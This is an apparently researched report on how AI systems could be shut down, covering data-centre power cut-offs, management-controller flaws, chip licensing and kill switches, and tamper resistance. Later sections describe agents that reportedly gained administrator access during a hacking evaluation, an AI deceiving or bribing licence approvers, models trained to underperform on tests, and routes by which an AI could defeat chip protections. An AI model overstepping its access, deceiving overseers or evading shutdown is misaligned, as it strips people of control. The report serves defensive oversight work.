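If someone disconnects the grid feed at a site whose batteries can carry the full load for five minutes, a common design figure, the servers keep running while the generators start. If the generators take over after ten seconds, the limit for "Type 10" systems in NFPA 110, the US standard for emergency generators, the batteries will have used about 3 per cent of their charge. The generators can then run until they are out of fuel. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least twelve hours of fuel on site.

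| Where someone cuts the power | How long the servers keep running |
|---|---|
| Grid feed only | At least 12 hours, or longer with fuel deliveries |
| Grid feed and generators | 5 minutes, on batteries |
| After the UPS on path A only | Indefinitely, on path B |
| After the UPS on both paths | A small fraction of a second |

Stopping the servers at once requires a breaker between the batteries and the servers on both power paths. Some operators, including Google and Meta, put batteries in the racks, so the power has to be cut inside the rack. A utility has even less control over a site that generates its own electricity, as xAI's first Memphis data centre partly did with gas turbines.

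### Emergency power-off

An emergency power-off (EPO) button opens all the necessary breakers together. The National Electrical Code, a set of model rules that most US states adopt, covers it in Article 645, on computer rooms. The room must have a way to disconnect all its electronic equipment, either at once or zone by zone, and a similar way to disconnect its cooling and ventilation. Authorised staff and firefighters must be able to reach the controls during a fire. If the room contains a UPS, the system must also disconnect the battery from its load, so that the servers can't keep running on stored power.

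Many data centres have no such button. Article 645 is optional. It allows more flexible wiring methods in exchange for the disconnect and other precautions, so a designer who follows the ordinary wiring rules can leave the button out. The code also exempts systems that must run continuously, including for business continuity. An exempt site needs fire detection and suppression, an approved procedure for removing power, and qualified staff who are always available to advise firefighters.

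Cutting the power to a data centre can take hours if there is no single switch. In March 2021, a fire destroyed an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg. The local fire service reported that crews met electric arcs more than a metre long at the door of the power room. Cutting the power took about three hours because the site had no universal cut-off.

Where a data centre has a shutdown button, pressing it often energises a shunt trip, the kind of device that opened the breakers at Salem when the operators tripped the reactor by hand. A broken wire in this circuit disables the button, and staff may not find out until they next test it. In a factory's emergency stop circuit, a broken wire would stop the machine instead. Data-centre designers accept the risk of a dead button because an accidental shutdown is so expensive.

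### Remote control or a hand on the breaker

Administrators can also switch a server off remotely through its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer with its own firmware, operating system and network address (TechSpot, *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws*, 2026). The BMC can therefore do this even if the server's main operating system has crashed or an agent has taken control of it. The BMC keeps running afterwards, so anyone who controls it can switch the server back on. A networked power strip can cut power to the BMC as well, but the strip's own small computer stays on.

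Software can't reconnect a cable that someone has unplugged. Electricians padlock an open breaker so that nobody can close it while they work on the circuit, and the same padlock would keep a rack off until someone came back with the key. Many large breakers have motors for remote operation, so software could close them unless someone has disconnected the motor or locked the mechanism.

At five seconds a cable, one person would need about 28 hours to unplug 10,000 servers with two cables each. A manual stop for a whole hall therefore has to use the breakers, each of which may feed many racks.

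Remote control is much faster, provided the network works. On 4 October 2021, a mistaken command during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet for about six hours. By the company's account, its out-of-band network failed too, so it had to send engineers to the sites, where physical security slowed them down. An operator that relies on a manual stop needs someone on site at all hours who can reach the breakers and has permission to open them.

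### Flaws in management controllers

In June 2025, CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC software to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The alert did not identify the attackers. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, this was the first BMC flaw on the list. Eclypsium found the flaw and sells protection against such attacks, but CISA's listing is independent evidence of the threat.

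The weakness was an authentication bypass. An attacker could use the controller remotely without valid credentials and install malware, alter firmware or damage the motherboard. SecurityWeek reported that the weakness received the maximum severity score of 10 and affected products from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. AMI had released a fix in March 2025, three months before the listing. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists the affected versions as 12 up to 12.7 and 13 up to 13.5. It also gives a deadline of 16 July 2025, for US federal agencies only, to apply the fix or stop using the product.

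Many controllers remain exposed. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* describes scans and more than a dozen new flaws that HD Moore of the security company runZero presented in August 2026. He found 86,000 BMCs reachable from the internet, 54 per cent of which had at least one of the flaws. Of more than 120,000 inside company networks, 29 per cent had at least one critical flaw. Many of the new flaws are less serious than the one in MegaRAC because an attacker must log in first. A week earlier, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reported that more than 36,000 internet-exposed controllers were still vulnerable to a flaw known since about 2013.

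These figures cover company servers in general, and a leading AI developer probably manages its servers better than a firm that leaves controllers open to the internet. But they show that separate hardware alone does not secure a management channel. Other equipment in the power path has similar problems. In 2023, the security firm Trellix reported nine flaws in a data-centre power-management program and a networked power unit, and the manufacturers then fixed them. Building-management systems, which often control the cooling, also run on networked computers. Servers overheat and shut down within minutes without cooling, so an intruder in one of these systems could stop a site that its operator wants to keep running.

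Two US agencies, NSA (2023) and CISA (2023), issued joint guidance on BMCs two years before the MegaRAC listing. They found that organisations often overlooked strong credentials, firmware updates and network separation. The guidance recommends all three, along with monitoring the firmware for unexpected changes. It also covers unused controllers, because someone may connect one by accident. SecurityWeek quotes the advice to treat an unused controller "as if it may one day be activated".

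The recommended way to separate management traffic from other traffic is a virtual network, which uses the same switches. This is cheap and much better than no separation, but an intruder who controls a shared switch may be able to reach both networks. Using separate cables and switches removes this risk. The controller usually also has a direct connection to the server it manages, through which administrators can read sensors or change settings. If the controller is to be an independent way to stop the server, that connection must not let software on the server change the controller's settings or cancel its commands.

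### Network links and the SL5 draft

Disconnecting a site's network instead of its power leaves the servers running, along with any agent whose model is on the same site. Investigators often prefer this because cutting the power erases the servers' memory, which may show what the agent was doing. However, staff need to know about every link to isolate the site. Large sites usually have cables from several carriers, and a management network may have its own backup connection to the outside.

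*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter arrangements for AI developers. This preliminary draft is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, with operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. It has no separate rule for management networks or BMCs, so its general rules apply to them. The protected network must not connect to outside networks. All equipment in protected areas must use cables, with any wireless functions removed or disabled, and two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is inside.

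These rules would keep management controllers off the internet, but they don't separate the controllers from the servers inside the protected network. The draft counts misaligned models as a kind of insider threat but leaves measures specific to them for later versions. It also does not specify how far to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that protected areas share.

The draft requires two people to approve certain privileged commands, and each organisation decides which ones. In the accompanying text, NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of this rule where safety depends on an immediate response. To avoid delaying a shutdown, an operator could let one person stop the servers but require two to restart them.

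The draft also includes a limit that works without anyone deciding to stop. Computers that hold a model's weights sit in an enclave, a separate part of the protected network, and hardware caps the rate at which data can leave it. If the weights take up two terabytes and the cap is one megabit per second, copying them out would take:

(2,000,000,000,000 × 8)/1,000,000 = 16,000,000 seconds, or about 185 days

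The same connection could carry about 125,000 characters of text per second. These figures are illustrative because the draft does not set a cap. According to the draft, the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. A cap slows the theft of a model and gives staff more time to notice it, but it doesn't prevent an agent from sending a short harmful command.

### Shutting down a whole site and checking that it is off

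Barnett and colleagues describe shutting down AI systems as "relatively technically straightforward" if the systems are confined to data centres, but copies may be running elsewhere. They give their top grade to a group of data-centre controls that vary widely in difficulty, including kill switches for chips, limits on the connections between chips, and inferring what chips are doing from outside measurements. The grade seems right for opening a circuit breaker but is harder to defend for outside measurements. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had concluded that identifying a workload from its power consumption is likely to be difficult when a state is trying to hide it.

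Checking that a site is completely off is easier than checking what it is running. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Barnett and colleagues give their top grade to periodic inspections, continuous monitoring and verifying that a chip factory has shut down. They suggest using satellite images and electricity monitoring to verify the shutdown. The same methods should work for a large data centre, because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat that its cooling system has to release.

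Servers can run on generators, so a meter on the grid feed would not be enough. Inspectors would need to measure the power between the batteries and the servers or confirm that the racks were physically disconnected. They would also have to account for the building's other electricity use. If each AI chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, one megawatt attributed to lighting and maintenance could instead power 500 chips. This matters more if an owner has many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could combine modest groups of chips, such as 5,000 at a time, into one large training run.

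Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Inspectors could then compare the chips at a closed site with the number delivered there. All of this requires the owner to let inspectors in. Nobody can use the meters at the remaining sites to verify that an undeclared site is off.

### Costs and reluctance to test

The work lost in a sudden stop may be the smaller part of the cost. Developers regularly save the state of a training run, so they lose only what the chips have done since the last save. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour and saves its progress every hour. A stop at a random moment wastes half an hour of work on average:

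100,000 × 0.5 × $2 = $100,000

Leaving the same chips idle for a day costs $4.8 million, so an operator may worry more about how long it will take to get permission to restart than about the stop itself.

Restoring the power can also cause damage. In May 2017, British Airways lost its computer systems after an engineer disconnected the power at a data centre near Heathrow. The airline's parent company said the main damage came from a surge when the power returned. The failure stranded about 75,000 passengers and cost roughly £80 million. During Facebook's 2021 outage, electricity use at individual data centres dropped by tens of megawatts. Engineers brought services back gradually because a sudden return to full load could have damaged electrical systems.

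Many data centres also host unrelated services, such as hospital records or payments, and staff will hesitate to press a button that stops all of them. Putting AI servers on their own circuits, with their own breakers and network links, lets staff shut them down separately. This separation has to be part of the original design, since rewiring a working site is itself disruptive.

The same costs discourage testing. The single channel in the earlier reliability example, tested once a year, would fail about one time in 114. If the operator of a power cut-off with the same failure rate tested it only every five years, the average probability of failure would be:

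(0.000002 × 43,800)/2 ≈ 0.044

It would then fail about one time in 23. To reduce this risk without blacking out the whole site, operators can test one zone at a time during planned maintenance or move work elsewhere first. Facebook had run drills that took whole data centres offline, but it had never practised losing the network that connected them.

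## How would an off switch inside an AI chip work?

Cutting the power works only at sites that the people ordering the stop can find and enter. An off switch inside an AI chip would travel with the chip, so it could also stop stolen, smuggled or hidden chips. Because an "off" message might never reach such chips, designers prefer a dead-man's switch.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI models, points out that a chip with this kind of switch can verify its licence entirely offline and that someone can deliver renewals by hand.

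### One licence cycle

Petrie's 2025 design places thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or data routing, and needs its own licence.

1. The chip powers on. The block's allowance is zero, so it does not perform its operation.
2. The block generates a fresh random number. The chip's owner passes the number to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
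3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for that number. The owner returns the licence to the chip.
4. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which is a permanent part of the circuit. It also checks that the licence is for the number it has just issued.
5. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts until it receives another licence.

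The public key can check signatures but can't create them, so the chip doesn't need to contain any secret. The owner can carry the messages without being trusted, because changing a licence makes its signature invalid.

The random number stops an owner from using an old licence again. Suppose that a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, renew every block's licence twice a day for five years:

1,000,000 × 10,000 × 2 × 1,825 ≈ 3.65 × 10¹³ licences

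The random number has 128 bits, so it can take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. The chance that a new number matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

Because the allowance starts at zero, this design would also make an ordinary power cut harder to reverse. An intruder who controls a server's management controller can switch the server back on, but the chips would not compute without new licences. The drawback is that the chips would also need new licences after every accidental power failure.

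### The size of 10,000 security blocks

The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The other parts are small, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion, so the share taken by 10,000 blocks would be:

(10,000 × 40,000)/80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

Ansari (2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against physical attacks. But blocks three times as large would still take up only 1.5 per cent of the chip, so size is unlikely to prevent manufacturers from adding them.

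Reliability could be harder, because one faulty block could stop legitimate computing. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of jamming during the chip's life, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a jammed one. Petrie expects manufacturers to control this risk as they do for the many other circuits in a chip.

Identical blocks also share any design flaw, so a single flaw could make them all fail. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block in one chip. Some would replace the random number with a permanent counter, some would use a different form of cryptography, and others would use no cryptography and instead check parts of a long secret shared with the authoriser.

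### Firmware, guarantee processors and counters

Security blocks require a new chip. A faster option is to change the firmware, the low-level code that runs on a device. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version of this approach called offline licensing. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and permits a certain number of clock cycles. The chip accepts only licences with a higher serial number than the last one it used, so it doesn't need to send out a random number first.

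Petrie's example licence permits 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.41 billion cycles per second, the speed of Nvidia's older A100 chip, it would last:

10¹⁵/(1.41 × 10⁹) ≈ 709,000 seconds, or 8.2 days

Petrie estimated that a basic version would take three months to develop and a more robust one would take six. He also estimated that within a year, an update could bring it to chips already sold. The H100 appears to have the necessary security features, including a check that blocks unapproved or outdated firmware. But the design relies on a few existing features to protect the whole chip, and Petrie acknowledged that it would be vulnerable to physical attacks.

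Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put the control in a separate processor. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed placing this processor between the AI chip and the outside world, with both the processor and the chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor, as later papers call it, could apply more detailed rules than on or off, such as requiring a licence only for computations above a certain size.

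The guarantee processor could also block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update every three months or so. To prevent governments from using updates to impose ever stricter rules, Petrie and colleagues suggested that chips could always return to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many may work together. This protects owners, but withholding an update would then restrict the chips without stopping them.

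A guarantee processor has to keep up with the data it controls. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 over the route to the wider network. Figures in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* imply that encrypting the memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11 per cent of the chip's own, compared with 3 per cent for traffic between neighbouring chips and 0.5 per cent for network traffic. The paper describes the network card as a promising place for the control, because a third party could replace the card without redesigning the chip. But the card carries traffic between servers, so it gives less control over work that fits inside one server.

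The cheapest approach would adapt counters that AI chips already have. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* divides any licensing system into a licence, a meter and a throttle that limits the chip when the licence runs out. Existing chips can measure arithmetic operations, memory transfers and energy use, so they already have much of the meter. Ansari considers the counters the weakest option against a determined opponent, because they are accessible through firmware and were designed for debugging.

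The throttle need not stop the chip completely. Ansari describes a RAND proposal that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so 100,000 unlicensed chips could still do as much work as 1,000 licensed ones. The proposal resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial service that sells licences to unlock processor features. The service shows that licensing hardware is practical, but Intel built it to collect payments, so it is not evidence that a licence could restrain a hostile owner.

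| Design | Where the control is | Without permission | Use on chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | The chip's existing security hardware | The chip refuses to compute | Yes, on chips with the right security features |
| Embedded security blocks | Thousands of circuits across the chip | Each block halts its own operation | No |
| FlexHEG | A separate processor beside the chip | The chip stops or follows basic rules | Possibly, by replacing a part such as the network card |
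| Adapted counters | Existing meters, with added limits | The chip slows down or stops | Partly, since the counters are already there |

### Licence length and the delay before a stop

A chip can keep running until it has used up its current licence, so there can be a delay before it shuts off. The table shows this delay for different licence lengths, for 100,000 chips in constant use, assuming that each holds one licence at a time and that their renewal times are evenly spread.

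| Licence length | Chips stopped one day after the decision | Total work done after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100,000 | About 2,100 chip-days |
| 1 day | 100,000 | 50,000 chip-days |
| 30 days | About 3,300 | 1.5 million chip-days |
| 90 days | About 1,100 | 4.5 million chip-days |

The delay could be longer than the licence suggests because the security blocks count operations rather than time. An allowance for one day at full speed would last ten days on a chip working at a tenth of its capacity. Firmware that counts clock cycles comes closer to measuring time.

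Owners may also have spare licences. Petrie's firmware design would ideally let a chip store several to avoid interruptions, but each one adds to the delay. Petrie suggests that regulators could require proof that an owner has used its old licences before issuing more.

A six-hour network failure like Facebook's in 2021 would stop every chip if licences lasted one hour, and about a quarter of chips if they lasted one day. Petrie recommends longer licences, for example of several days, to leave time to restore communication by another route, such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand.

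Frequent renewals also create network traffic. If each of 10,000 blocks sends a 128-bit number, one renewal requires 160 kilobytes per chip, or 16 gigabytes for 100,000 chips. Over a connection capped at one megabit per second, the illustrative limit used earlier for protecting model weights, this would take about 36 hours, which would make daily licences impossible. Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes per chip would reduce the time to just over two hours, but would require far fewer blocks or shorter numbers. Petrie also expects operators of isolated data centres to worry that the outgoing messages could carry stolen data.

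An authoriser could issue long licences in normal times and shorter ones when the risk rises. FlexHEG allows this by making the interval between updates adjustable. But a chip with 60 days left on its licence can still run for those 60 days, so the authoriser would have to shorten the interval well before it needed a quick stop.

### The Princeton prototypes

A switch that responds to a signal can act much faster than one that waits for a licence to expire. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, April 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a design in which a trusted monitor outside the chip sends an encrypted 64-byte message. A circuit on the chip checks the message against a stored secret key and, if it is genuine and new, disables or slows the chip. The point where the circuit reads the message is hidden from the operating system and the AI model,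 and no software interface lets them bypass it.

Forzani implemented the switch in the code used to specify digital circuits and verified it on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The switch accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones, and changed states correctly. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, which would be roughly a millionth of a second at the A100's speed. The cryptographic circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

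Delivering the message is less certain. Forzani hid it in ordinary-looking sentences that the chip decodes by running a language model. Analysis showed that the sentences can be told apart from normal text and that the decoding looks different from normal use of a model. Forzani names both as priorities for improvement. The switch is also not fail-safe, because the chip keeps running if no message arrives. Combining the switch with licences could stop the chip quickly if the message arrives and more slowly if it doesn't.

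A follow-up paper from July, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), focuses on slowing chips down. Ma and Forzani argue that a complete shutdown is too disruptive when nobody is sure that a model is dangerous. In simulations of an A100, they restricted different parts of the chip's memory system while it ran typical language-model calculations.

The best restriction depended on what the model was doing. Reducing one memory cache to an eighth of its size cut performance by 80 per cent while the chip processed a prompt, but by only 3 per cent while it generated an answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly had almost exactly the opposite effect. A system meant to slow both stages would need to combine restrictions or switch between them.

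An 80 per cent cut makes an hour's work take five hours. This could give people time to investigate, but an agent could still finish a harmful task that needed little computing. The restrictions took full effect on prompt processing within about 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. The paper equates 80,000 cycles with about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's speed they take only about 0.06 milliseconds. The restrictions slowed most of the six non-AI programs tested much less than they slowed the targeted AI calculation, so a shared chip might remain useful for other work.

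### How ready are these switches?

None of these designs is close to routine use in AI chips. In a review published six days before Forzani's thesis, Ansari rates hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", the third of four readiness levels, which covers plausible ideas without working prototypes. The thesis provides a tested circuit design, but a commercial product would also need a manufactured chip, a secure way to issue keys, and an authoriser that can serve very large numbers of chips.

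Aarne, Fist and Withers, whom Ansari cites, estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such controls. Deploying them widely enough would take about another 4 years. If companies began in January 2027, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reaches a similar range by a different method. It estimates that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to make older ones uncompetitive for developing the most advanced AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The paper, published in April 2025, also argues that the technology should be ready by 2027. New chips could not meet that target on the paper's own estimate, which is a good reason to consider firmware and replaceable parts, as the paper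 does.

Both estimates assume that manufacturers cooperate. They also describe when new chips become dominant, not when the old ones disappear. If total computing power doubled every ten months, chips without a switch would fall to about 4 per cent of the total after four years, even if all of them still worked. That may be acceptable if the goal is to limit the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of chips, but an agent that needs only a few could run on the old ones.

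Firmware licensing could, in theory, arrive sooner. Petrie's one-year estimate dates from April 2024, but Ansari's review two years later still lists hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that need research.

US lawmakers are closer to requiring chips to report their location than to requiring off switches. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. In November 2026, it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

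The industry association that Nvidia belongs to had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this. Tracking alone would not stop a chip, but an authoriser could use it to decide which licences to withhold.

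### Misbehaving AI on licensed chips

Most of these designs are meant for problems other than an AI system that resists being stopped. Petrie mainly aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and leaves open how an authoriser should decide whom to approve. A company running a dangerous agent by mistake would normally be an authorised owner. Its chips would keep receiving licences because the licence cycle includes no check on what the agent is doing.

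The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face illustrates the problem. Had OpenAI's chips needed daily licences, those licences would probably have been renewed more than twenty times between 27 June, when staff let the hacking evaluation continue despite an alert, and 19 July, when they began stopping the runs. Once the company decided to act, ending the runs through software was probably faster than waiting up to a day for licences to expire. Withholding licences might then have kept leftover programs from using the same chips.

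Withholding a licence is also an imprecise way to stop one agent, because each licence applies to a whole chip. A cloud company may run many customers' work on the same chip and move an agent between chips. To be sure of stopping the agent, the authoriser might have to withhold licences from a whole data centre.

Ma and Forzani similarly criticise earlier hardware proposals for concentrating on people who should not have the chips and neglecting the possibility that the model itself is the threat. Their design assumes that an AI may control all the software on the host computer but cannot alter the chip. However, it relies on other systems to detect misbehaviour. They suggest either a detector on the chip, which would need advances in understanding how models work, or a signed message from a trusted authority. Either way, the restriction does nothing until the detector or the authority recognises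 the problem.

Chip licences are better suited to a broad stop that can wait for hours or days. Petrie gives the example of a leading developer discovering that a common training method produces power-seeking systems capable of creating biological weapons. Without first having to identify a particular agent, an authoriser could then stop renewing licences for every chip with a switch, including chips in places unknown to inspectors.

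FlexHEG might also prevent some dangerous systems from being created. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest that chips could require regular capability tests during training and halt the training if a model scored above a set limit. This interlock would depend on accurate tests, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to design tests that work when someone has trained a model to underperform on them.

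## How well does tamper-resistant hardware hold up, and who could misuse it?

An owner who wants to run a chip without a licence can work on it in private for months. No protection is certain to hold under those conditions, so designers try to make an attack too expensive, or at least ensure that someone notices it. If they succeed, whoever controls the switch can shut down other people's computers, which is a different danger.

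### What a security certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that store keys and use them to sign or encrypt data. Its four levels require increasing physical protection.

| Level | Main physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show whether someone has opened the device |
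| 3 | A strong casing, and circuits that erase unprotected keys if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole device that detect an attempt to get in from any side, and a response to abnormal voltage or temperature |

A laboratory tests the module against these requirements, but does not estimate how long it would withstand a particular attacker. The certificate covers only the parts inside a boundary the manufacturer defines. A module that checks licences could reach level 4 while the processor beside it, which does the computing, had no protection. Devices can also leak secrets through their timing or power use. The standard has a section on such leaks, but NIST introduced it without approving any tests for them.

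IBM's 4758, a security processor for banks, was certified at the top level of an earlier version of the standard. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted banking keys from one without breaking into its casing. They exploited a flaw in IBM's banking software, which the certificate did not cover.

AI chips have much less protection than the 4758 had. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI accelerators leave physical attacks out of their threat models, which define the attackers a product should withstand. Their draft standard calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, where data must be unencrypted during processing. It also calls for accelerators that can block access by the host computer without relying on the host's own processor, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips do. Because these features take years to develop,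 they urge AI companies to approach chipmakers while a chip is still being designed.

Other security specialists have similar priorities. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts for *AI Security Priorities*. Hardware protection for models and data in use came fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant module for model weights came eighth. Both are mainly defences against theft, but an off switch would need much of the same engineering.

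### Commercial, non-state and state attackers

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers because hardware that stops one may not stop another. The first tier is companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. They would mostly look for weaknesses in the firmware or in the way a chip checks its licence. Ansari thinks existing techniques, such as refusing unsigned firmware, can deal with them in principle.

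A limit that Nvidia built into its own graphics cards held up less well. In early 2021, Nvidia began selling cards that ran at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more of them would go to gamers. Within a month, it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that removed it from most of the affected cards. Nvidia was only trying to manage a shortage and may not have built the strongest protection it could, but the people who defeated it had no motive beyond extra income.

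The second tier is well-resourced groups outside government that operate where the authorities leave them alone. They can buy equipment for physical attacks, but would probably use it only on selected chips. States, the third tier, have laboratories that can take a chip apart and edit its circuits, but the work is slow. If each chip took a laboratory a week, ten laboratories would need about 19 years to alter 10,000 chips. Ansari is more worried that a state could insert a back door during design, packaging or manufacture, which would put it in every chip of a production run.

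### Seals, samples and nuclear safeguards

Ansari recommends that protection against states leave evidence of tampering, without claiming to be tamper-proof. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors use seals, cameras and records to detect whether a country has diverted nuclear material but can't physically prevent it.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose an owner has altered 1 per cent of a very large stock and inspectors choose 300 chips at random. The probability that they choose at least one altered chip is:

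1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the owner has altered only one chip in a thousand, inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same probability. If they recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, they need roughly twice as many. Sampling therefore works well for catching an owner who unlocks chips by the thousand, which is Petrie's main concern, but it is poorly suited to finding the few chips that a single agent might need.

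Evidence of tampering is useful only if somebody can act on it in time. In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals from its nuclear facilities and expelled the inspectors. Other governments knew almost immediately, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The owner of a large chip cluster could move faster, since the cluster would already be built and a training run takes only months. This is a reason to combine seals with a tamper response that disables the chip, as the FlexHEG designs do.

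### Attacks on protected computing in 2025

Many server processors have a protected mode called a trusted execution environment, which keeps a program and its data hidden even from whoever runs the machine. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed report that lets someone elsewhere confirm which program is running and that the protection is on. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, suggests using this mode to verify how people use AI chips without secretly monitoring them.

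In October 2025, academic researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the protected modes of current Intel and AMD server processors when the attacker has physical access. According to SecurityWeek, they built the equipment for less than $1,000. They could extract secret keys, including the keys that sign attestations, which are reports that a machine is running in protected mode. With those keys, an attacker could also undermine the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips and run AI workloads without the protection that the attestation was supposed to guarantee. A regulator who relied on attestations would have to trust everyone with physical access to the machine.

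Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of its Xeon processors as affected and states that the company still does not promise to prevent such physical attacks. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and planned no fix. There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive.

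A lasting repair would require new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for it as unrealistic. The paper notes that an earlier Intel design for consumer machines resisted this kind of attack but was discontinued, partly because of its effect on performance. It instead proposes that organisations vouch for the machines.

These results are strong evidence against simply reusing today's protected modes to restrain a chip's owner, since anyone who can afford a rack of AI chips can easily afford the $1,000. They don't show that a purpose-built off switch would fail, because the processors had no tamper-responding enclosure.

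### What an AI system could do without physical access

An AI system running on a server cannot attach equipment to that server, so to defeat a chip's protection it would need a flaw it can exploit through software, a stolen signing key or a person's help.

Tom's Hardware reports that an attack called Fabricked, presented at a 2026 security conference, gave a malicious cloud host full access to memory that AMD's protected mode was supposed to shield. The attack could also forge attestations, and it succeeded every time without physical access. The researchers say AMD has released fixes. AMD has also fixed a flaw in how some of its processors checked signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor's operation. That flaw could have let someone with administrator rights load malicious microcode.

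In both cases the attacker already needs extensive control of the host machine. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure in July 2026, but such access doesn't necessarily include the hosts' firmware. Petrie's security blocks would be a smaller target than a protected mode because they contain no firmware or secret key. Their security would depend on the circuit having no logical errors and the authoriser keeping its private key safe.

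Companies sometimes lose control of their signing keys. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ leaked two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, along with the means to use them, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. An authoriser could store its key in a level 4 module, but an intruder who controlled the authoriser's computers might be able to make the module sign false licences without seeing the key. The people who approve licences are another weakness because an AI system could deceive them or offer them something they want.

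Research on AI systems as attackers of this kind is at an early stage. Participants in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked modelling how an AI system might attack its host infrastructure as the fifth most cost-effective priority.

### AI in the search for hardware flaws

AI tools help people find flaws in hardware and firmware, whether to fix or exploit them. In March 2025, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had used an AI assistant to help find 20 flaws in three open-source bootloaders, the programs that start a computer before its operating system. The researchers estimated that the assistant had saved them about a week, and models have improved a lot since then.

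The same abilities are useful before a chip is made. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an automated AI workflow to identify what needed protection in one component of an open-source Nvidia accelerator, describe a threat and write tests. In simulation, the component forwarded 30 of 31 requests without checking whether the sender had permission. Another part of the system may do that check, so this is not necessarily a flaw in a finished product. Hasan and colleagues conclude that AI can speed up verification considerably, but that engineers must confirm its output through simulation and formal proof.

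Defenders have an advantage while a chip is being designed, because they have the complete plans and can correct any mistake. The circuit is fixed after manufacture, so a chip that enters service in 2028 may have to withstand attacks that use AI models from 2033. Updates can repair firmware, but an owner who benefits from a flaw has no reason to install them, which is one argument for making a chip's licence depend on regular updates.

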